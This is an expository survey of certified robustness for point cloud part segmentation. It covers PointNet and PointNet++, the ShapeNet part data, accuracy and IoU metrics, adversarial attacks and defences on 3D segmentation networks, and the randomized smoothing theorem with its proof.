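# Certified robustness of point cloud part segmentation

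## Part segmentation, its networks and what a certificate promises

Part segmentation divides a 3D object into parts by giving every point on its surface a label, such as wing or engine for an airplane and seat or leg for a chair. Neural networks do this well on clean data, but an attacker can cause wrong labels by shifting the points. A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a label stays the same under any change to the points within a stated limit. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) and *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) brought such certificates to part segmentation. Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich co-wrote both papers.

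### Point clouds and the ShapeNet part data

A point cloud is a set of N points in space. LiDAR scanners and depth cameras produce point clouds, and researchers also make them by sampling points from the surfaces of computer-aided design (CAD) models. Each point has three coordinates, so the set can be stored as an N×3 matrix with one row per point. Kamal, Kumar and Prabhakaran (2026) explain in *A Survey on Deep Learning Architectures for Point Cloud Classification and Segmentation* that a colour or a surface normal (the direction perpendicular to the surface at that point) can be appended to the coordinates. All N! orderings of the rows describe the same object, so a network should give each point the same label whichever ordering it receives.

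Fischer and colleagues write segmentation as a function $f: \mathcal{X}^N \to \mathcal{Y}^N$ that assigns a label to each of N points, where $\mathcal{X}$ is three-dimensional space and $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of part labels. The label of point i, $f_i(x)$, depends on the whole cloud x, because telling a wing from a tail requires information about the rest of the object. Moving one point can therefore change the labels of points that did not move, and this causes most of the difficulty in certifying segmentation.

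The standard test bed is the ShapeNet part data set, which holds 16,881 objects from 16 categories, annotated with 50 part labels. Each category has two to six parts, and the official split puts 14,006 objects in the training set and 2,874 in the test set, according to *Channel-Level Relation to Attentive Aggregation with Neighborhood-Homogeneity Constraint for Point Cloud Analysis* (2026). The categories vary widely in size: *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) lists 5,271 tables and 3,758 chairs, together more than half of the data, but 66 rockets and 55 caps. All the objects are CAD models, so they lack the noise and missing regions of real scans.

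Experiments commonly use 2,048 points per object. Fischer and colleagues centre each cloud at the origin and scale it so that the furthest point lies at distance 1, so a displacement of 0.01 is one percent of the distance from the object's centre to its furthest point. The network usually receives the object's category along with the points. Qi and colleagues also restrict the output to the parts of that category, so an attack on a mug can cause handle points to be labelled as body but not as wing.

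### PointNet and PointNet++

PointNet was the first widely used network to take raw point clouds as input. It deals with the ordering problem by treating every point identically and then combining the results with an operation that ignores order. First, one small network h, with the same weights for all points, turns each point's coordinates into a vector of K features. Then, for each feature separately, PointNet keeps only the largest value that any point in the cloud attains. This step, max-pooling, yields a single vector of K numbers, the global feature, which describes the whole shape:

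$$u = \max_{i=1,\dots,N} h(x_i)$$

A further network takes u as input and classifies the object. For segmentation, PointNet appends u and a 16-entry vector marking the object's category to each point's features. Another shared network maps each combined vector to scores for the possible parts, and each point is labelled with its highest-scoring part. Two small alignment networks also apply learned transformations to the points and their features along the way.

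To see how max-pooling affects robustness, suppose one of the features is a point's height. The pooled value is then the height of the topmost point. An attacker can move points around below the topmost one, or delete them, without changing the pooled value, but lifting the topmost point or adding a new one above it changes the value. Qi and colleagues prove more generally that every cloud has a critical set of at most K points that determines the global feature, and that deleting any of the others leaves that feature unchanged. They took this as an explanation of why PointNet tolerates missing and noisy points, and it is a good one for random corruption. But an adversary can use the critical points to choose where to attack. Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, start their search for harmful extra points at those positions.

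PointNet pools over the entire object in one step, so it captures little local shape. *PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) adds local shape in stages. The part segmentation version first picks 512 well-spread centre points by farthest point sampling, which repeatedly selects the point most distant from those already chosen. Around each centre, it gathers the neighbours within a radius of 0.2, expresses their coordinates relative to the centre, and runs a small PointNet on the group. It repeats this on the result with 128 centres and a radius of 0.4, then pools everything into one global vector. Because the task requires a label for each of the 2,048 original points, the network then passes features back level by level to the full set. At each level, every point receives an average of the features of its three nearest summary points, weighted by inverse squared distance, and the network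 joins this average to the features it computed earlier at that level.

Sampling and grouping make yes-or-no choices, so a tiny shift can move a point into or out of a neighbourhood, or change which centres are sampled, and so change the computation itself. This makes it harder to bound the network's outputs mathematically. Lorenz and colleagues certify the simpler PointNet and leave its successors to future verifiers. Fischer and colleagues could use PointNet++ because their method only needs to run the network many times on noisy inputs.

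Both networks are old, but their clean accuracy is only slightly below that of newer ones. On the usual overlap score, which the next part defines, PointNet reaches 83.7 and PointNet++ 85.1. The strongest PointNeXt variant (a 2022 refinement of PointNet++) listed in *Efficient Point Cloud Processing with High-Dimensional Positional Encoding and Non-Local MLPs* (2026) reaches 86.9. *GAPrompt++* (2026) describes the benchmark as close to saturation, with few methods above 87 because of annotation noise and inherently ambiguous parts.

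### Accuracy and overlap

Per-point accuracy is the share of points with the right label. Intersection over union (IoU) is computed separately for each part. It is the number of points that carry the part's label in both the prediction and the annotation, divided by the number that carry it in either. The average IoU over an object's parts is the object's mean IoU, or mIoU.

Suppose a mug has 100 points, 90 on the body and 10 on the handle, and a network labels the whole body correctly but mistakes half of the handle for body. Its accuracy is 95%. The IoU is 90/95, or about 0.95, for the body and 5/10 for the handle, so the mean (mIoU) is about 0.72. The error therefore lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points and mIoU by about 28. The two metrics also differ on real data, where a PointNet variant in *A Persistent Homology Design Space for 3D Point Cloud Deep Learning* (2026) has 93.8% accuracy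 and an mIoU of 83.3.

Two conventions affect the published mIoU scores. When a part is absent from both the prediction and the annotation, Qi and colleagues count its IoU as 1. Authors can also average over all objects (instance mIoU), so that tables and chairs dominate, or within each category first (class mIoU), so that 55 caps count as much as 5,271 tables. PointNet has an instance mIoU of 83.7 and a class mIoU of 80.4.

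Certification adds a third possible outcome for a point, abstention, which can affect accuracy and mIoU differently. Suppose the system abstains on the five doubtful handle points instead of labeling them body. Accuracy stays at 95%, because an abstention does not count as correct. Under the definition that Fischer and colleagues use for images, which ignores abstention as a class, the IoU of the body rises to 1 and the mean to 0.75. A certified model can therefore have a higher mIoU than the network inside it without labeling more points correctly.

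Certified accuracy also depends on the denominator. If 95 of the mug's 100 points have correct labels and a certificate covers 76 of those, the certified accuracy is 76% of all points but 80% of correctly labelled points. Fischer and colleagues report a percentage of all points, while Lorenz and colleagues report a percentage of correctly labelled points, so their headline figures are not directly comparable.

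### What the attacker may change

No network can keep its labels under every change, since an attacker who can move all the points can turn a chair into a lamp. Every certificate therefore starts from a threat model, the set of perturbations an attacker may choose from. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) describes the standard setting, in which the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its weights and may pick any input within a distance ε of the original.

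For moved points, let δ be the N×3 matrix of displacements. Three norms are in use to measure its size:

- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of all 3N squared entries. It works as a single budget for the whole object. With 2,048 points, a budget of 0.45 pays for moving every point by about 0.01, or for moving one point by 0.45 and leaving the rest alone.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry. It confines each point to its own small cube and sets no limit on how many points move. At ε = 0.01 an attacker may shift all 6,144 coordinates by 0.01 at once, which amounts to an ℓ2 norm of about 0.78.
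- The ℓ0 norm, as applied to point clouds, counts the points that change and ignores how far they go.

A radius is meaningful only if its norm is known. Point clouds also pose a difficulty that images do not. A pixel stays in place when its colour changes, but a point that moves may land on a different part of the object, as Fischer and colleagues note. Its old label may then no longer be sensible, but the certificate still requires it.

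Norms of this kind pair each point in the new cloud with one in the old, so they stop working when an attacker adds or deletes points and changes the number of rows in the matrix. For added points, Xiang and colleagues use measures that need no pairing. Their version of the Hausdorff distance is the largest squared distance from an adversarial point to its nearest original point, and the Chamfer measure is the average of these squared distances. Another option is to count the points added or removed, which is the natural budget for a certificate. In segmentation, the guarantee can then only cover points present both before and after the attack, because an added point has no true label and a deleted point no longer receives one.

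The remaining family consists of deformations that a few parameters control. Lorenz and colleagues treat rotation, shearing, tapering and twisting this way. Rotation by an angle θ about the vertical axis sends every point (x, y, z) to

$$(x\cos\theta - y\sin\theta,\; x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta,\; z)$$

and the threat model is a range of angles, say from −10° to 10°. The attacker has one number to choose, yet every point off the axis moves. If all 2,048 points lay 0.5 from the axis, a turn of 10° would have an ℓ2 norm of about 3.9, nearly nine times the budget in the example above. A modest ℓ2 certificate therefore gives no protection against ordinary rotations, and a rotation certificate gives none against a single displaced point.

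### Bounds from above and below

For a given network and threat model, a point is robustly correct if the network labels it correctly under every perturbation the threat model allows. Researchers want to know the share of such points, but they can't check infinitely many perturbations one by one, so they bound the share from above and below.

An attack searches for a perturbation that does damage, and some points may survive only because the search was poor. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because certified points are safe against every attack within the threat model, including those not yet invented, while some of the remaining points may be robust in a way the method is too coarse to prove. If accuracy under attack falls below certified accuracy at the same budget, there is an error in the proof or the code. *Enhancing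 Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) runs strong attacks on certified image classifiers and confirms that accuracy under attack stays above the certified figure at every budget.

The bounds on robust accuracy can be too far apart to be useful. For one ordinarily trained text classifier facing synonym substitutions, *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) could not certify any predictions, and attacks lowered accuracy only to about 50%, so the true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 0% and about 50%.

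Certifying each point separately adds another source of slack in segmentation. An attacker must choose one perturbed cloud, and a perturbation that changes the predicted label of point A may not change that of point B, and vice versa. A point-by-point certificate cannot certify either point, even if no single attack can change both labels. Even a perfect certifier of this kind could therefore report a lower figure than the accuracy under the worst possible attack.

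Some verifiers fail to certify an individual label only when a damaging perturbation exists. Li and colleagues call such verifiers complete. But complete verification is NP-complete and does not scale to networks of common size, so practical methods fail to certify some robust labels.

Certificates can also be deterministic or probabilistic. A deterministic certificate follows from bounds computed over all allowed inputs, and it cannot be false if the mathematics and the code are right. A probabilistic certificate relies on random samples, so an unlucky draw can produce a guarantee that does not hold. Randomized smoothing, for example, decides each label by a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. The user sets the tolerated risk α in advance. Fischer and colleagues use α = 0.001 for the object as a whole, so the probability that all the labels certified for that object are valid is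 at least 99.9%. The risk comes only from the certifier's own sampling, so an attacker cannot make a false certificate more likely by trying more perturbations.

A smoothing guarantee applies to the system that takes the vote, not to the ordinary network inside it, so an attack on a plain PointNet++ gives no upper bound on the robustness of its smoothed version. Deterministic methods certify the network itself. Both kinds of guarantee cover only changes to the input of a finished model. *Position* (2025) stresses that they do not cover threats such as backdoors planted in a model or theft of the model.

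## What attack experiments on point cloud segmentation found

Researchers have shown repeatedly that small, deliberate changes to a point cloud can ruin its segmentation. Nearly all of these experiments use scans of rooms and streets, where the labels are whole objects such as chairs and cars. Hardly any attack part segmentation on ShapeNet. Much more has been published on attacking and defending object classifiers, including the clearest cases of defences that seemed to work until an attacker adapted to them.

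### How a gradient attack works

To fool a classifier, an attacker only has to push one wrong score above the right one. A segmentation network produces thousands of labels, and a single perturbation has to spoil as many of them as possible. The attacker therefore adds up a loss over all the points and follows the gradient of the sum. Let $Z_{i,k}(x)$ be the network's score for label k at point i, and let $y_i$ be the true label. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation*, build their loss from the margin by which the true label leads:

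$$L(x) = \sum_{i} \max\Big(Z_{i,y_i}(x) - \max_{k \neq y_i} Z_{i,k}(x),\; 0\Big)$$

The attacker wants to bring L down to zero. Suppose a point on a mug's handle scores 4 for handle and 1 for body. It adds 3 to the sum, and it adds less as the score for body catches up. Once body is ahead the point adds nothing, so the attack turns to the points that are still right. (In the paper's printed formulas the attacker maximises this sum, which would strengthen the correct labels. The sign is presumably a slip.)

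The norm-bounded form of the attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a small random perturbation δ and repeats one update:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\big(\delta - \gamma\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(x+\delta))\big)$$

For every coordinate of every point, the gradient gives the direction in which a small shift raises the loss. The attacker moves each coordinate in the opposite direction by a fixed step γ. Using only the gradient's sign keeps a few points with very large gradients from dominating the update. Clipping then pulls back any entry beyond ε, so the result stays within the ℓ∞ budget. Xu and colleagues take up to 50 steps with γ = 0.01, each taking about 0.3 seconds.

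An unbounded attack instead sets no budget and looks for the smallest perturbation that achieves the attacker's goal. The attacker minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size, the loss L, and a smoothness penalty on the distance between each point and its ten nearest neighbours. Xu and colleagues adapted this method from Carlini and Wagner's attack on image classifiers and run it for up to 1,000 steps. A bounded attack estimates the accuracy left at a given ε, which can be compared with the accuracy certified at the same ε. An unbounded attack gives a distance at which labels are known to change, so no valid certificate for those labels on the same network can have a larger radius in the same norm.

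Either form can serve two goals. A performance degradation attack aims to give points any wrong label, and its loss covers all points. In an object hiding attack, the attacker chooses the points of one object and the label they should receive, for example labeling a whiteboard as wall. The margin in the loss is then the score of the highest-scoring other label minus the score of the desired label. Success is the share of the chosen points that receive the desired label, and a good hiding attack leaves the labels of all other points unchanged.

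### Attacks on indoor and outdoor scenes

Xu and colleagues ran these attacks on PointNet++, ResGCN-28 and RandLA-Net. Their study, published in its final version in 2023, is still the most detailed of its kind. ResGCN-28 is a graph network that links each point to its 16 nearest neighbours, and RandLA-Net handles very large scans by sampling points at random. Most of the tests used S3DIS, a set of indoor scans with colour and 13 labels, cut into clouds of 4,096 points. The team also attacked RandLA-Net on Semantic3D, which has eight labels and 30 outdoor scans of more than 100 million points each.

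Unbounded colour attacks on S3DIS reduced average accuracy from above 80% to 7.9% for PointNet++, 6.8% for ResGCN-28 and 7.5% for RandLA-Net. These figures are close partly because the attack stops once accuracy drops below 7.6%, about the rate of random guessing among 13 labels. Accuracy varied more under the bounded attack, which left PointNet++ with 19.1%, ResGCN-28 with 42.2% and RandLA-Net with 59.6%.

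Random colour noise of the same ℓ2 size as the unbounded attack lowered accuracy by only 3.5 to 6.2 percentage points. On Semantic3D, the noise lowered it by about 19 points, while the attack reduced RandLA-Net's accuracy from 98.3% to 16.0%. The networks therefore tolerate noise in most directions but fail in a few that an attacker can find using gradients. Randomized smoothing depends on that tolerance.

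Flat objects were easy to hide. With the unbounded attack, all three networks labelled over 90% of the points on windows, doors, bookcases and boards as wall. Tables and chairs were harder to hide. Only 38% of table points and 18% of chair points changed to wall on PointNet++, though more than 80% did on RandLA-Net. Xu and colleagues suspect that more complex shapes are harder to relabel. Outdoors, the attack could change the label of about 95% of car points to vegetation. The equivalent in part segmentation would be relabelling an airplane's engine as wing, which is also a change between neighbouring labels.

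### Moving points and changing colours

The figures above all come from changes to colour, which standard ShapeNet part clouds don't have. A smaller experiment by Xu and colleagues is more relevant to part segmentation because it compared changes to colour with changes to coordinates. They attacked ResGCN-28 and measured the size of each change by the number of points altered. At regular intervals, the attack restored the 100 points that contributed least and continued to alter the rest. Accuracy without an attack was 85.9%.

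| What the attacker changed | Bounded: points changed (of 4,096) | Bounded: accuracy left | Unbounded: points changed | Unbounded: accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 2,994 | 16.5% | 4,065 | 27.6% |
| Colours | 1,130 | 12.1% | 1,635 | 9.0% |
| Both | 2,407 | 31.1% | 2,519 | 12.6% |

The attack that moves points also succeeded, but it had to move most of the cloud. The unbounded version moved practically every point and still left accuracy three times as high as the colour attack did. The point counts are ℓ0 measures, so they can't be compared with an ℓ2 certificate.

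Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the network groups points. ResGCN-28 computes a point's features from its nearest neighbours. When the attacker moves points, those neighbours change, but the gradient used to choose the move was computed for the old grouping. On S3DIS, more than 88% of neighbourhood points were different after a coordinate attack. Changing colours does not change the neighbourhoods, so successive steps build on each other. This explanation is plausible and fits the yes-or-no choices that PointNet++ makes when it samples and groups points. But it only explains why damaging perturbations are hard to find, and they may still exist close to the original input.

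Ciprián-Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining 3D Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation Models Through Adversarial Attacks*, studied the same question to explain models' predictions, asking which points a label depends on and how far they must move before it changes. They extended a method for classifiers from Tan and Kotthaus (2023), *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*. The attack ranks points by their influence on the prediction. It first shifts only the most influential point, then adds the next 50 after each failed attempt. The loss lowers the probability of one chosen class at the points that originally had it, with a penalty for distance. The attack succeeds when the IoU between the class's original and new sets of points falls below a set threshold.

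Ciprián-Sánchez and colleagues, like Xu and colleagues, found that changing the colour of very few points was enough for an attack to succeed. Attacks that could only move points needed considerably larger changes against most of the architectures. PointNet++ seems to be an exception. In their chair examples, which also include the newer Point Transformer V3 and a convolutional network called KP-FCNN, the displacement that defeats PointNet++ is too small to see. This matters for certification because Fischer and colleagues used PointNet++ inside their smoothed model.

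The two studies differ on whether an attack made for one network works on another. When Xu and colleagues tested PointNet++ on colour attacks computed on ResGCN-28, its accuracy was 39%, less than half its usual level, and they called the attacks transferable. Ciprián-Sánchez and colleagues found mid-to-low transfer for both colour and coordinate attacks. The attacks' different aims may explain this. An attack that changes every label in a scene can lose some of its effect on a second network and still do substantial damage, whereas one that stops as soon as the first network mislabels a single class has little effect to lose.

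Many LiDAR networks for street scans first project the points onto a range image, whose pixels store distances. Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation*, found that this projection weakens an attack on the 3D points, because rounding to pixels erases part of it. On LENet, a network of this type, a 3D attack lowered IoU from 0.527 to 0.444, while an attack applied directly to the range image lowered it to 0.365. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026) adds ℓ∞ attacks on the same network. On the SemanticKITTI dataset, the strongest ℓ∞ attack lowered mIoU from 64.7 to 34.7, compared with 41.7 for the strongest ℓ2 attack. The ℓ2 figure is identical to one Gkillas and colleagues had already published, so the two papers should probably not count as independent confirmation.

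Attacks that add or delete points work well against classifiers but did little against segmentation. In *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions* (2023), neither kind reduced the IoU for cars on Cylinder3D, another LiDAR network. The paper's explanation is that segmentation requires a prediction for every point. Deleting a few decisive points from a car may change a classifier's label for the whole object, but a segmentation network must still label each remaining point, and most of those points still have their surroundings.

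### The missing attacks on part labels

Almost no published attacks target the part labels of ShapeNet. Several attack papers list ShapeNet Part among their data sets, but they use it for object classification. *Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (2022) reports success rates above 90% against PointNet, PointNet++ and CurveNet trained on ShapeNet Part, where success means that the network assigns the object to the wrong category. *NoPain* (2025) and *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (2025) use the data in the same way. *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* (2025) mentions point cloud segmentation only as future work.

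The closest test to an attack on part labels is ShapeNet-C, which applies random corruptions to part segmentation: rescaling, jitter, rotation, and dropped or added points. *Target-Guided Adversarial Point Cloud Transformer Towards Recognition Against Real-world Corruptions* (2024) lists errors relative to those of DGCNN, a graph network whose score is set at 100. PointNet averages 117.8 and PointNet++ 111.2, but the scores vary widely by corruption. PointNet++ scores 85.6 when points are dropped at random from the whole object, but 198.3, almost twice DGCNN's error, when they are dropped in clumps. PointNet does worst under rotation, at 143.8. Because the corruptions are random rather than chosen to cause errors, the scores indicate which kinds of change are worth certifying against but do not estimate the worst case.

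The percentages for scenes may not hold for parts. A ShapeNet object is complete, centred and free of background, and the network knows its category, so each point has only two to six possible labels. This should help the network. But the boundary between a wing and a fuselage is less distinct than the one between a chair and the floor, and an attacker can succeed by changing a point's label to that of a neighbouring part. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

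### Sparse and transferable attacks on classifiers

Xiang and colleagues began research on point cloud attacks in 2018 and fooled PointNet in more than 99% of cases. Later researchers have tried to fool models with fewer points or without access to the model they are attacking.

Attacks needed to change very few points. Tan and Kotthaus fooled popular classifiers almost every time by moving a single point. Max-pooling makes this possible, and PointNet also uses the pooled global feature for segmentation, so moving one point could in principle affect labels all over the object. More recent methods spread a small change over a selected group of points. *Less Is More* (2025) selects points that have a greater effect when moved together than the sum of their separate effects, and reports 100% success with very few modifications. The method in *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on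 Point Cloud Classification* (2025) randomly splits the cloud into disjoint subsets, scores every combination of them by the damage it does minus a penalty for distortion, and perturbs only the best combination.

Attacks are much weaker when the attacker has no access to the target network. The attacker then computes a perturbation on their own surrogate network and hopes that it also works on the target. *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* reports that the point-shifting attack of Xiang and colleagues succeeds practically always on the network it was made for, but at most about 3% of the time on others. This is despite a generous ℓ∞ budget of at least 0.18, which allows every coordinate in a cloud of radius 1 to shift by almost a fifth of the radius.

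Newer attacks transfer better between models. With a budget of 0.18, *Topo-ADV* (2026) reports 21.2% success for perturbations made on DGCNN and tested on PointNet, and 22.9% in the other direction. The best rival in the same comparison reaches 24.8%. *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) improves on earlier methods by describing each cloud as a mixture of prototypes for its class and searching only a low-dimensional set of changes, which prevents the attack from exploiting quirks of the surrogate. According to *NoPain*, older attacks fail most often when the surrogate and victim have very different designs, such as PointNet++ and a transformer. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives a defender some protection, though less each year, while certificates do not rely on secrecy.

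### Defences without proofs

The simplest defences clean the input before the network receives it. Simple random sampling discards points at random, while statistical outlier removal discards points that lie unusually far from their neighbours. *DUP-Net* (2018) combined outlier removal with a second network that adds points back to the cloud. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023) describes a later method, IF-Defense, which removes outliers and then moves the remaining points until they form a smooth, evenly covered surface.

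These methods have only partly helped on segmentation. Xu and colleagues tested random sampling and outlier removal on ResGCN-28. Against the bounded colour attack, random sampling raised accuracy from 42% to 46%, and outlier removal raised it to 47%. Against the unbounded attack, random sampling raised accuracy from 7% to only 11%, while outlier removal raised it to 41%. For range images, Gkillas and colleagues trained a small network that undoes the perturbation step by step. Under their strongest attack on SemanticPOSS, a set of campus scans, the network raised IoU from 0.344 to 0.451, recovering about 58% of what the attack had removed.

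Results for object classification look far better. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *APC*, trained a small network to add a correcting displacement to every point. Across eleven attacks on ModelNet40 objects, it raised PointNet's average accuracy from 6.0% to 84.7%, close to its 87.6% on clean data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PWAVEP*, propose a method that needs no training. They argue that an inconspicuous perturbation consists mostly of fine jitter between neighbouring points, so their method scores points for suspicious jitter, deletes the top 1% and smooths the next 9%. Accuracy under five attacks rose from below 10% to between 66% and 99%, depending on the network and the data.

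The history of DUP-Net gives reason to doubt how much of this would hold up against an attacker who knows about the defence. Its outlier filter computes each point's average distance to its two nearest neighbours and deletes the point if that distance is more than 1.1 standard deviations above the mean. Deletion is a yes-or-no decision with no gradient, which the *DUP-Net* paper presents as an advantage because it makes a second attack difficult.

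Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, adapted the attack to get past DUP-Net's filter. At each step they noted which points the filter would delete, treated that choice as fixed, and computed the gradient through the remaining points. This reduced DUP-Net's accuracy to 0.0%, compared with 84.5% under the original evaluation's attack, which targeted the undefended classifier. The adapted perturbations were about twice as large, with a mean ℓ2 norm of 1.62 instead of 0.77, but Sun and colleagues judged them almost indistinguishable to the eye. Even an ordinary ℓ∞ attack at ε = 0.01 reduced accuracy to 5.4%.

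Sun and colleagues broke a second defence, GvG-PointNet++, in a similar way. It learns to predict the object's centre from each local group of points and ignores groups whose prediction is far off. The original test had attacked only the classification loss. When they included the centre predictions in the loss, accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.16 fell from 16.9% to 4.4%. Both defences had made the gradient less useful to a standard attack without removing the harmful perturbations.

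Current benchmarks do not fully reflect this lesson. Jung and colleagues list DUP-Net at an average accuracy of 72.3% with PointNet, six years after Sun and colleagues reduced it to zero. Both results can hold because the eleven attacks in the newer comparison target the bare classifier, and the defence then cleans up the result. The same caveat applies to APC's own 84.7%. When Jung and colleagues trained APC on a single type of attack, it reached 86.2% against that attack and averaged 74.8% against the others, so its strength depends on training on similar attacks. The dependence is starker for an ordinary denoiser in the supplement to *APC*, which keeps accuracy at 84% against plain PGD but only 7% against an attack that keeps neighbouring points together.

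PWAVEP leaves a different opening for attackers. It assumes they prefer fine jitter because it is hard to notice. But a slow bend of the surface uses as much of an ℓ2 budget as jitter of equal energy, so an attacker limited only by ℓ2 could try to shift the perturbation into the part of the spectrum that PWAVEP leaves unchanged. The five attacks in the evaluation all predate the defence. Some recent work does test attacks adapted to a defence. *Improving Adversarial Robustness for 3D Point Cloud Recognition at Test-Time* (2024), for example, includes attacks on the internal features of a diffusion model used as a purifier.

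Adversarial training, which adds attacked clouds to the training data, has held up better because there is no separate filter to circumvent. Sun and colleagues found that max-pooling limits its effectiveness. Replacing max-pooling in PointNet with a learned operation on sorted features raised accuracy under attack by 28.5 points, to 47.0%. They preferred adversarial training to certificates, whose lower bounds they considered unhelpful in practice. Jung and colleagues object to smoothing because it needs 100 to 10,000 passes through the network, whereas APC adds 0.002 seconds. Both objections have some merit, but the 47.0% was measured against one 200-step attack, and a better attack could lower it.

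### When an attack fails

Some of the attacks tested by Xu and colleagues clearly fell short because the search was poor. An attacker who may change both colours and coordinates can do everything that a colour-only attacker can. Yet the bounded attack on both left ResGCN-28 with 31.1% accuracy, while the attack on colours alone changed fewer points and left it with 12.1%. In another test, the cloud that best withstood the bounded colour attack kept 99.85% of its labels correct. Under the unbounded attack, no cloud kept more than 18.3% of its labels correct, although the average perturbation was smaller.

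Attacks on LiDAR networks also raise the suspicion that gradient attacks can overstate robustness. *LiDAR-SHIELD* includes the Square Attack, which queries the network without computing gradients. It lowered mIoU on SemanticKITTI to 19.5, compared with 34.7 for the strongest gradient attack. Unless the Square Attack had a larger budget, the gradient attacks missed perturbations that it found with less information about the network. For image segmentation, *SegPGD* (2022) reports lower mIoU than plain PGD with the same number of steps, and the only change was how the attack weights correctly and wrongly labelled pixels as it proceeds. Testing with PGD alone would therefore have overstated those networks' robustness.

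A successful attack proves that the network is vulnerable, since anyone can run the network on the perturbed cloud and check the result. For certified part segmentation, the useful counterexamples would come from attacking the smoothed model, with gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input and an ℓ2 budget equal to the certified radius or slightly above it. Attacks just above the radius would show how much of what remains uncertified is actually vulnerable.

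## Randomized smoothing: the proof, and its extension to thousands of labels

Randomized smoothing labels each point by a majority vote over many noisy copies of the cloud. A small displacement hardly changes which noisy copies are likely, so it can shift the vote only slightly, whatever network is used. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) calculated the largest possible shift for classifiers, which give one label to a whole input. SegCertify, by Fischer and colleagues, extends the method to models that label thousands of points at once.

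### The theorem for one label

Pick one point of the cloud and ignore the labels of the others for now. Let x be the whole cloud and f(x) the base model's label for the chosen point. Let ε be Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, independent for every coordinate of every point. The smoothed model g returns the label that f is most likely to give under this noise:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big)$$

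Suppose f returns label c with probability p, and p is above one half. Then g still returns c for the cloud x + δ, for every displacement δ with an ℓ2 norm below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5, about 0.67 for 0.75, 1.64 for 0.95 and 2.33 for 0.99. If σ is 0.25 and the base model labels a point as wing in 95% of noisy copies, wing remains the majority label under any displacement of the cloud with a norm below 0.41.

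The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. With 2,048 points and σ = 0.25, a typical noise matrix has an ℓ2 norm of about 19.6, nearly 50 times that radius. Cohen and colleagues suggest thinking of the noise as drowning out the small adversarial change.

### Why the theorem holds

For a fixed displacement δ, the noisy copies scatter around x + δ instead of x, and the proof must show that more than half of them still receive label c. Because p is all we know about f, the proof must hold even for the least favourable base model consistent with p.

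Let A be the set of all clouds that f labels c, and let p be the probability that a noisy copy of x lands in A. In the worst case, A is the set with probability p under noise around x that has the lowest possible probability under noise around x + δ. To build this set, rank all clouds by the ratio of their density under noise around x + δ to their density under noise around x. Then add clouds from the lowest ratio upward until their total probability under noise around x reaches p. Swapping any of them for clouds with a higher ratio and the same total probability under noise around x would raise the set's probability under noise around x + δ. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians have used since 1933 to find the most powerful test between two distributions.

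For two Gaussians with the same σ, the ratio is

$$\frac{\mu_{x+\delta}(z)}{\mu_x(z)} = \exp\left(\frac{\delta^{T}(z-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Although a cloud of 2,048 points has 6,144 coordinates, this formula depends on the cloud z only through δᵀ(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst set is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

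Measure that position in units of σ and call it t. Under noise around x, t is a standard normal variable, so the worst set consists of all clouds with t ≤ Φ⁻¹(p). Under noise around x + δ, t has the same bell curve, shifted towards the boundary by ‖δ‖₂/σ. The share of copies that still receive label c is then at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is above one half exactly when the expression in the large brackets is positive, that is, when ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p). For the wing point with p = 0.95, a displacement of 0.2 lowers the share to about 80% at worst, and one of 0.41 can lower it to 50%, where the guarantee ends.

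This radius is the largest that can be proved without knowing more about the base model. For any shift longer than this radius, Cohen and colleagues construct a base model that has the same probabilities at x but whose smoothed label changes. The earlier bounds of Lecuyer and colleagues and of Li and colleagues gave smaller radii from the same information.

A particular label can be robust well beyond its certified radius. For example, a base model with a one-dimensional input might return the wrong label on a short interval centred on x and the right label everywhere else. If the noisy input lands in that interval just under half of the time, the right label wins narrowly and the theorem certifies a radius close to zero. But shifting the input away from x in either direction makes the noisy input less likely to land in the interval, so the smoothed label never changes and the true radius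 is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues also prove a version that uses the probability $p_B$ of the runner-up label:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

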